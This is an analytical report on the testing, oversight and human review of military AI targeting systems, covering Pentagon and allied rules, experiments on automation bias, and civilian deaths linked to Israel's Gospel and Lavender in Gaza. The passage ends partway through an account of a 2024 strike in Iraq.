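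It is hard to predict whether the update will loosen the rules. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the memorandum reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements and lists removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" among its aims. The memorandum also orders officials to develop standard methods for testing high-security AI systems. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update may relax the requirement for human judgment in non-lethal or lower-risk cases. Gallego asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by software recommendations as well as by weapons. Covering those recommendations would mean extending the directive to decision-support software. A yearly review suits a technology that changes every month, but it also gives officials a regular opportunity to weaken the rules.

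### A smaller test office and faster approvals

The Pentagon has an independent test office, headed by the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the post in 1983 so that the people who buy weapons wouldn't be the only ones to evaluate them, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. The office can report bad results but can't veto a weapon. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff of 94 by about half. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

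Other testers are closer to the people who want the weapons. The Joint Task Force for Autonomous Warfare is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Putting testers and users together can speed up repairs, as it did when soldiers working on Maven told developers that bad weather confused the algorithms. But a task force that must field drones also has a reason to approve them in testing.

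In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones, and the Pentagon issued a "corrected copy" in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Under the memo, legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*).

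This is fairly reasonable for guns that fire at drones over a military base, where delay can kill people and a mistake will often destroy only a machine. It would be a bad way to approve targeting software. A retrained vision model may look identical to its users but fail on different vehicles than the earlier version did, so much would depend on who decided whether a change was material. Requiring officials to justify every refusal also makes it easier for them to say yes when they are unsure.

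The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, has examined how military AI projects follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. It surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 projects, including some that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are across all the projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage. The division that helps projects apply the principles was also short of staff. In February 2026, it had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

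### The civilian-harm programme

An army has to learn when its strikes have killed civilians in order to find out whether an approved system works in war. The Pentagon published a plan for this in August 2022, a year after the Kabul drone strike, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported on the plan's progress in May 2026.

By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, two senior officials separately proposed closing or sharply reducing the plan's main institution, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department had already stopped work:

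- **Staff.** The centre lost its leaders and many of its staff. It had once employed 40 civilians, according to The Intercept (2026). An official at one military command said it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025.
- **Data.** The Army stopped paying for a shared platform for recording civilian harm. The platform had passed three of five milestones and was due to open on 1 October 2025.
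- **Oversight.** The steering committee met seven times between December 2022 and December 2024, and had not met again by September 2025.

None of the 11 objectives was complete when the schedule ended in September 2025. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon may not be complying with its civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have and follow.

The programme had problems before the cuts. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions. The Joint Staff disputed several findings and said the department was still meeting its legal duties, but the inspector general wrote that the Joint Staff supplied no new evidence. The under secretary for policy rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law. Just Security reports concerns that the inspector general's office may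 no longer be politically independent, because the new inspector general has past ties to the Trump administration. If so, a report this critical of the administration is more credible.

For AI, the most serious loss is probably the data platform. It would have given investigators incident reports in a single format to compare with records of which strikes involved software. On the day the inspector general's findings came out, the American commander in the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate some reports of strikes, according to The Intercept.

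A smaller gap concerns the words officers use for degrees of certainty. The plan required the Joint Staff to standardise them, but the inspector general found that the Joint Staff's work might not meet the plan's intent. If "probable" means 60 percent to an analyst and 90 percent to a commander, even a well-tested confidence score can mislead once someone puts it into words.

### Bills in Congress

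Several members of Congress want to turn parts of Pentagon policy into law. The broadest proposal is in the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026. It would make the directive's review process law and set criteria for testing. Systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The independent test office would check that the systems work against an enemy that adapts. A new repository would hold reports of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association notes that the bill also largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons.

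MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes separate bills introduced by three senators. Elissa Slotkin's would forbid autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation. Kirsten Gillibrand's would restrict fully autonomous weapons and require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. Adam Schiff's has the strongest retesting requirement, a new review whenever the AI in a weapon changes significantly, and would protect staff who report safety problems. However, Slotkin's rule might do little to prevent hasty approvals. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a September hearing warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

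None of these proposals had become law by early December. The full House has passed its own defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The committee version of that bill required the Pentagon to update its directive but left it to decide most of the details. The two chambers still have to agree on a final text, and Senator Tim Kaine expects them to settle it together with military spending, Defense Daily reports. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Jack Reed, whose bill shaped the Senate committee's text, is in line to chair that committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the provisions fail this month, they could return with a better chance of passing, though the president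 could still veto them.

### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's rules cover more than the American directive because they apply to AI across defence, including software that only gives advice. The Ministry of Defence published them in November 2024 as JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The main parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and project teams must assess both ethical and technical risks. The rules put into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, one of which requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure".

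Under that principle, the project team for a program that marks rocket launchers in drone video first has to define its intended use and acceptable performance. The intended use might be limited to open country by day, and the standard might be that the program wrongly marks fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. The team then has to produce evidence that the program meets that standard, which would mean trials on footage the developers had never seen, exercises with the analysts who would use the program, and attempts to fool it with decoys. After deployment, the team must keep reviewing and testing performance, especially if the software continues to learn or the army moves it somewhere new.

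The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented. Under the rules, the project team sets the real one, so a weak team could set an easy target and meet it. The ministry also oversees its own compliance. The policy is public, but the ministry doesn't routinely publish the assessments that project teams make under it, so outsiders can't check whether the targets are adequate.

### NATO and Australia

NATO planned to certify AI projects against a common standard. A review board of lawyers, engineers, officers and ethicists from member countries started work on the standard in February 2023, and NATO (2023) said it would be ready by the end of that year. The standard was meant to turn the alliance's principles into concrete checks, particularly on governability, traceability and reliability, and to include quality controls.

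Almost three years after the deadline, there is no public sign of a finished standard, or of any system that NATO has certified or refused to certify. The alliance's revised AI strategy of July 2024 still called for a shared system of testing across its members, which suggests that much of the groundwork was unfinished. A version of the standard may exist inside NATO, but companies and citizens can't judge a system against a standard they can't read. NATO also couldn't easily force a member to stop using its own software.

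Australia has been unusually open about how it reviews weapons, although it does not publish the results. It explained its Article 36 reviews at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, and in 2019 it described controls that apply from a weapon's design, through testing and training, to the evaluation of each attack. Defence lawyers do the reviews, starting early in a weapon's purchase, and a later modification can require another review. Devitt and Scholz, two of the researchers behind MinAI, also helped write a method for military AI projects. The method, which was advice from researchers and not official policy, includes a checklist, a table of ethical risks and a fuller assurance plan for riskier projects.

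### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Independence of the tester | Publication of results | Power to stop use | Duty to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 reviews | Each country reviews its own weapons | Not required | Each country decides | For new weapons; the treaty doesn't define "new" |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior officials outside the project but inside the Pentagon | No; Congress gets a yearly report | Reviewers can refuse development or fielding; the deputy secretary can waive the review | After a substantial change |
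| JSP 936 | The ministry oversees itself | The policy is public, assessments usually aren't | The ministry's own officials | Regularly, and for new settings |
| NATO standard | Unknown | Nothing published | Members control their own systems | Unknown |
| Australia | Defence lawyers | The procedure, not the results | The defence department | When a modification calls for it |

The regimes do best on retesting and worst on independence. None gives a body outside the defence ministry the power to take a system out of use. Publishing all test results wouldn't fix this, and armies have good reason to keep some of them secret. A list of the camouflage patterns that defeat a model, for example, would be very useful to an enemy.

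The most valuable change would be to make approval lapse automatically when the software, the place or the type of target changes, and to let only an independent tester renew it. Now, someone usually has to object before an approved system is withdrawn, and may have to argue with a commander in the middle of a war. With automatic lapse, whoever wanted to keep using the system would have to produce new evidence. The tester could show the detailed results to a few cleared members of Congress or parliament, and publish the approved uses, the expiry date and any refusals.

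The main objection is that testing is too slow, since testers may need two months to examine a program that its developers update every month. An army could keep using the certified version while testers examined the next one. In an emergency, commanders could get a short waiver if a named official signed it and the legislature was notified. Troops would sometimes have to fight with an older model that finds fewer launchers. That seems acceptable for software that picks targets near civilians, but perhaps not for a gun that defends an isolated base against drones.

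The United States could build this on the Senate committee's bill, which already gives the test office a role and requires records. Congress would have to make sure the bill covers software that nominates targets, and add the automatic expiry. It would also have to pay for enough testers, since an office with half its former staff can hardly retest every important update.

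## Do people still judge for themselves when AI recommends a target?

An army that lets software recommend targets relies on people to notice when a recommendation is wrong. They may accept a machine's output with too little checking (automation bias) or reject its advice even when it is as good as a person's or better (algorithm aversion). Either error can kill civilians. An officer might approve a strike on a family because the software marked their car, or go ahead with a strike after dismissing the software's correct warning that there are children inside the target.

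In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe two forms of automation bias. In errors of commission, people follow bad advice despite evidence against it. In errors of omission, they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them, for example by overlooking a red cross that the software hadn't flagged. People may defer to a machine because it seems objective and checking it takes effort. They may also defer so that they feel less guilty if things go wrong, which psychologists call moral buffering.

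Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. Experiments with military people are newer, and their results conflict.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had been fighting Iranian gunboats and mistook the plane for an attacking fighter. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

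They give this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do, but it doesn't clearly show that. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the plane climbing while members of the crew reported it descending towards them. These crew members seem to have misread the display rather than distrusted it. More trust in the machine wouldn't have helped someone who already thought it showed the plane descending.

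American Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, one battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile built to attack radars. The signal that should have marked the plane as friendly had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general and had covered too little about identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as it changed course. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook it for a missile.

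An order to trust the computer more might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado. The crews needed a way to tell when the computer was right, and they had very little time to find one.

### A rebuilt targeting system in Israel

The largest of the recent experiments took place in Israel. For *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) built a close replica of a real targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants considered possible strikes based on intelligence from either the software or human analysts.

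Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated this gap, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data. The commenter also writes that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

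This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a computer's judgement to a person's, but weaker evidence that they check the computer's advice well. Suppose officers approve 90 of 100 targets that colleagues propose but only 80 of 100 that software proposes. These officers show algorithm aversion, but if 30 of the software's targets are wrong, they have still approved at least 10 wrong ones.

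Shandler and colleagues report that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation and less aversion to the software. But here too, if officers become more willing to approve the software's targets, civilians benefit only when the extra targets are the right ones.

Testimony from Gaza describes officers approving targets in as little as 20 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with a strong aversion to AI recommendations. Participants in an experiment may take more care when they know researchers are watching, and they don't have a queue of real targets waiting.

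### Friend or enemy at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy to look at pictures of aircraft and decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. Each picture had a right answer, which the cadets had to work out from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and the cadets could keep or change their answer. Half of the advice was wrong. The researchers also described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

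For comparison, they used 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
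| Switched to a wrong AI answer when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The public barely responded to the information about testing. This suggests that the cadets based their trust on how well the adviser had been tested, as an army would want.

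The last row of the table is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues call the result algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals suggest otherwise. If 702 people do five easier rounds each and get AI advice in 45 percent of them, there are about 1,580 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 they counted. So the figures probably include people who had already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch.

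If so, the study also understates how often people abandoned a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, which is close to chance. If both groups were as accurate in the later rounds, the cadets abandoned a correct answer about one time in nine when the AI contradicted it, and the public about one time in three. The cadets' advantage would then be larger than in the published figures.

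Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge they can't prove it. More of the cadets than the public had studied science or engineering. The cadets also took the test three years later, when many people had already seen chatbots make mistakes.

### Rifles and cameras in Australia

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of labels that vision software puts on a screen. Australian cadets played a gunner protecting colleagues with a remotely controlled weapon 500 metres away. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past the colleagues. In some clips the stranger then produced a rifle or an oddly shaped camera, and in others a gun or a phone. The cadets were to shoot only if they had positively identified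 hostile intent.

A third of the clips in the full set had correct labels, a third had wrong ones and the rest had none. In August 2024, 54 cadets watched clear footage. The labels had no significant effect on their decisions, so the researchers darkened and blurred the footage and showed it to 27 other cadets in September. The labels again had no significant effect. With clear footage, cadets made the right decision 78.6 percent of the time when the labels were correct and 75.9 percent when they were wrong. With blurred footage, they did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, probably by chance.

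The cadets were confident in what they could see for themselves, as the researchers suggest, but they were often mistaken. The study estimates that when clear footage showed a stranger in military clothing and the label was wrong, cadets decided correctly 94 percent of the time if the stranger held a rifle but only 32 percent if the stranger held a camera. They shot the person with the camera about two times in three. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but the analysis found no sign that they did. However, it estimated one effect for rifles and cameras together, so it could have missed a benefit limited to cameras.

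A more likely explanation is that the cadets learned to ignore the labels. Many reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. That was sensible, since about half the labels were wrong, but we can infer little from it about how they would treat software that was right 95 percent of the time. The second round had only 27 people, so the study could also have missed a fairly large effect. Participants in that round said wrong labels had harmed their decision-making in 45 percent of cases and correct ones had helped in 38 percent.

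### A robot that guessed

An earlier study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), had a much more worrying result. Participants saw eight pictures of places for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Nobody told them that the robot's opinions were random.

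In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed their answer in 67.3 percent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, worse than guessing. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children. A humanlike robot had only slightly more influence than a machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

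Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. However, the participants could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory, and never found out whether it had been right. Those who changed their answer had averaged about 49 percent confidence in it, compared with 66 percent for those who kept theirs. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so people might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger. The participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues note that the task doesn't resemble real military targeting.

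### Moral advice, and what officers say

Advice can also influence moral choices. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with an adviser for three months of command exercises. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose whether to save all the civilians and let about 6 million soldiers die, save all the soldiers and let about 4 million civilians die, or compromise.

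When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. The adviser then recommended the option with the fewest civilian deaths, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed again. Some might have changed their minds without any advice, since the study had no group that answered the question several times without an adviser.

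Several cadets wrote that they didn't trust a computer's moral judgement, but the robot's advice changed the same proportion of minds as the human adviser's did. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask officers whether they trust AI.

Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and reported the results in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). Each officer rated nine imaginary uses of AI with randomly varied features. They trusted AI more when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, stayed under some human control or was subject to international oversight. According to Lushenko's summary in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, they questioned the merits of working with machines in a war against a near-equal power. The answers show what kind of system officers would like to have, but the survey didn't test whether they would catch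 its mistakes during real operations.

### Why the results differ

The studies used very different tasks, and they didn't all mean the same thing by bias:

| Study | Could people check the advice? | Quality of the advice | What would count as bias towards AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandler and colleagues | Better in the second experiment, which gave more information | The comparison was between AI and human sources | Approving more strikes when the intelligence came from AI |
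| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, in the easier rounds | Wrong half the time | Switching to a wrong AI answer |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Yes, though less easily in blurred footage | About half the labels were wrong | Making more mistakes when labels were wrong |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Only from memory | Random | Reversing a decision when the robot disagreed |

The two studies' findings conflict partly because they define bias differently. Holbrook's participants might have deferred even more to a human adviser, in which case they would not have been biased by the Israeli study's definition. The Israeli participants preferred human sources, but they could still have accepted many wrong recommendations from the software.

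People's ability to check the advice probably explains more. The West Point cadets, who could look at the wings and tail, mostly kept their own answers, while Holbrook's participants, who had nothing left to look at, mostly deferred to the advice. An analyst checking a lorry on the screen is more like the cadets, and an officer who has only a man's name and a score is more like Holbrook's participants. If this explanation is right, human review protects people least when software selects them from their phone records and contacts.

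High stakes seem to make people somewhat more careful. Aversion in the Israeli study was strongest when many civilians might die, and Holbrook's participants were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. But most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed, because wanting to avoid a terrible mistake didn't help them remember which symbol they had seen.

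None of these experiments reproduced the pace of a busy headquarters. The West Point cadets had only seconds for each aircraft, but they did just ten timed rounds. Some of the Australian cadets found the 20-second clips too slow. Fatigue could make people's judgement worse. In a test of detecting undersea threats, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that tired people became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues didn't improve performance even when people were alert.

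The experiments also mostly leave out errors of omission, because they start by giving a person something to judge. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) raises a problem close to Davidovic's, that AI determines which options reach the commander. In Talbert's example, aircraft have only minutes of fuel left and the software highlights a single building. The commander may assess that building carefully but never learn about the clinic next door, which the software failed to mark.

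### Why reliable software gets less checking

People tend to check a machine less when it is almost always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Users who keep seeing mistakes keep looking for them, but after checking a hundred recommendations and finding nothing wrong, they may come to see checking as a waste of time and stop paying attention before the next mistake comes.

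An experiment with radiologists shows how quickly people can come to rely on AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong.

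The radiologists were trained professionals who could see the image themselves, so being able to check advice isn't enough if people have stopped doing it. Early experience may partly explain why they behaved so differently from the Australian cadets. The radiologists' first ten suggestions were correct, while many cadets soon saw a wrong label and stopped trusting the rest.

Better software can therefore lead to more mistakes. Suppose it makes 20 errors in every 1,000 recommendations and staff miss 30 percent of them, so 6 get through. An update then halves the errors to 10. If staff still missed 30 percent, only 3 would get through, but they relax and miss 70 percent, so 7 do. Halving the software's errors increases the number that get through whenever the share that staff miss more than doubles.

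### What helps people catch mistakes

Explanations are among the measures with the best evidence. They reduced aversion among the Israeli personnel, and in a periscope simulator, *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* found that meaningful communication from an automated aid helped 98 students judge when to trust it. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The most useful explanation for an officer is probably one that can be checked, such as the side-view picture that made the software classify the tube as a launcher. Assuring the officer that several sources agree may make a wrong target more convincing.

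The evidence for training is promising but indirect. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, and experience gave radiologists some protection against it, but neither study randomly assigned people to training. An army could easily do so by training a random half of a class before an exercise and the other half afterwards. The Patriot inquiry suggests teaching people to recognise false alarms as well as threats.

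Designers can also make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this in simulated criminal trials, starting with 150 people in Spain. Wrong AI advice misled participants more when they saw it before judging for themselves. But Holbrook's participants always answered first, and most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. Committing first probably helps most when people can go back to the evidence.

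Holbrook and colleagues suggest forcing a delay, so that people deliberate for a set time before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. None of the studies described here tested a forced delay on decisions to attack.

They didn't test a second reviewer either, although it is an obvious safeguard. A second check helps most when it is independent of the first, so the second officer should start from the raw video or a separate source, without seeing the software's label or the first officer's decision.

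Some precautions don't depend on the operator's alertness. For example, a rule that blocks any target whose database entry is more than a month old would work just as well if the operator were exhausted. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* argues that armies must take precautions to verify targets at every stage, and that some of these must lie outside the operator's role. The paper's argument is legal, and it doesn't measure how many mistakes such precautions would prevent.

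### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing experiment would test officers and analysts whose job is to approve targets. The researchers would film a large staged exercise, so they would know which lorries carried launchers and which carried pipes. They would then randomly assign the staff to review the same targets with no advice, with advice from human analysts or with advice from AI. The human and AI advice would be identical, including the mistakes. The experiment would show automation bias if the group with AI advice approved more wrong targets than the group with human advice, and algorithm aversion if it rejected more correct ones.

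The experiment, like an exercise with planted errors, would need tired staff, errors as rare as in real use, and a mix of slow and wartime-paced shifts. Because the errors are rare, it would have to be large. To distinguish a group that misses 20 percent of the errors from one that misses 30 percent, researchers would need about 290 errors in each group by the usual statistical standards. If 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong, each group would have to review 29,000 targets, which takes nearly 100 shifts at 300 targets a shift. They would need still more shifts because one careless person's misses aren't independent. This would be expensive, but feasible for an army that plans to use such software on thousands of targets.

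The exercise should include targets that staff can check by eye and people linked to an armed group only by data, played by actors with invented phone records. It should also include protected sites that the software fails to mark, to measure errors of omission. Once the researchers know how often staff miss mistakes, they could repeat the exercise with source data on the screen, a forced delay or an independent second reviewer.

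Suppose staff missed as many errors from human advisers as from AI advisers, but missed far more as the pace rose. The army's main problem would then be the pace, and making staff more suspicious of AI would do little to solve it. If staff caught most mistakes about lorries but hardly any about people, commanders could reasonably rely on human review for lorries but not for people.

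## Civilian deaths in campaigns that used AI targeting

Nobody has run such an experiment, and the evidence from war is much poorer: counts of the dead, testimony from officers and a few official statements. Armies that had AI targeting tools killed hundreds or thousands of civilians in Gaza, Yemen and Iran. But to know whether the software caused those deaths or prevented others, investigators would need to know how many people would have died without it.

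### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military reportedly used Lavender to mark people as suspected militants, and a second program, the Gospel, to find buildings and other sites. According to the NZ Herald, the Gospel searches a vast store of intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social media posts, and produces coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other targets. Soldiers can use its image recognition to compare years of satellite pictures and find small changes in farmland that may be signs of a buried launcher. A former military leader who worked on the systems said this reduced a week's work to 30 minutes. An intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a target bank.

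Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the division running the Gospel produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021. But only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in that war came from the Gospel. In the next war, Israel said that by 1 November 2023 it had struck 11,000 targets in Gaza in 23 days, or about 480 a day, according to Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm in war, has documented more than 6,000 likely civilian deaths in the first month of that war.

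The Jewish Institute for National Security of America reviewed the 2021 war and found a flaw in the Gospel's training data. Analysts had discarded their records of things they had examined and rejected as targets, so the software had many examples of targets and few of anything else. A program trained this way could learn what a weapons store looks like without learning how many ordinary sheds look the same. Israel may have fixed this before 2023.

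According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's target lists, which were reportedly about 90 percent correct. Officers didn't have to find out why the program had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. That check might reveal that a woman now had the suspect's phone, but not that he had given it to his son or brother.

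The officer who gave the figure of 20 seconds per target also spoke of approving dozens a day. His account suggests that the army expected very little checking, whether or not there was time for more, although the figure is usually taken as a sign that officers had too many targets to check. Three dozen targets at 20 seconds each take only 12 minutes, and ten minutes on each would have taken six hours. He may, however, have had other duties.

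The Israeli military gives a different account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says its analysts must independently confirm that each target meets the legal definition. It also says it assesses expected civilian harm separately for each strike, and denies having had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The vetting described in the NZ Herald is closer to this account than the testimony is, but it concerns the Gospel, not Lavender.

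Both accounts could be partly true, since the military is describing its rules and the officers are describing what they did in the first weeks of the war. The testimony comes from six anonymous officers, so it can't show how common such quick approvals were. The military could settle much of this with its own logs of how long staff spent on each name and how many names they rejected.

### How many bystanders commanders accepted

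Commanders also set limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. According to the copy of the original investigation in the AI Incident Database, two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender marked. It had previously allowed none in attacks on low-ranking militants. It several times allowed more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander. Other testimony suggests that the limit for junior operatives changed during the war and was at one point as low as five.

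These limits could matter more than the accuracy of the list. In a hypothetical example, an army bombs the homes of 100 people on a list that is 90 percent correct, and each bomb kills four bystanders. The bombs kill 400 bystanders and the 10 people wrongly listed, or 410 civilians in all. A perfect list would have prevented the ten mistaken strikes and saved 50 of these people. A stricter limit that halved the bystander deaths in each strike would have saved 200, even with the faulty list.

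People also chose where and how to attack. Officers said the army preferred to bomb junior operatives at home, where they were easier to find. An Israeli intelligence source quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) said that when a three-year-old girl dies in her home, someone in the army has decided that her death was "a price worth paying". Officers also said the army often used unguided bombs because it didn't want to waste expensive ones on unimportant targets. The military replies that most of its munitions are guided and that trained pilots can drop the others accurately.

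A limit of 15 bystanders for each junior operative is far more dangerous when software supplies thousands of names than when the army can find only a few. The software and the permissive limits may each have made the other deadlier, so it would be a mistake to attribute some of the deaths to the software and the rest to the limits.

### An officer can distrust the list and still approve it

In an experiment, Shandler and colleagues found that Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve strikes based on AI. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, complains that legal scholars often assume without evidence that officers defer to machines. The complaint is fair, but the Gaza testimony is worrying even if it isn't evidence of automation bias.

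Participants in the experiment decided for themselves whether to trust the source, but in Gaza, if the testimony is right, the army had already decided that for its officers. An officer could dislike Lavender and still approve its names, because the army had adopted the list and wanted more targets. One officer knew the list contained mistakes but defended using it, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth much staff time, so "you're willing to take the margin of error of using artificial intelligence".

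If that attitude was common, training officers to be more sceptical of AI would have saved few people. Commanders would have had to require a proper check and accept fewer strikes. Comparing how often officers rejected names from Lavender and from human analysts would help show which explanation is right. If they rejected Lavender's names more often but still approved nearly all of them, they were averse to the software and also provided very little protection.

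### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack in Jordan had killed three Americans. One strike hit a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. In *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026), the family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, said he was standing a few metres away. His brother Anmar said it took two days to gather his remains.

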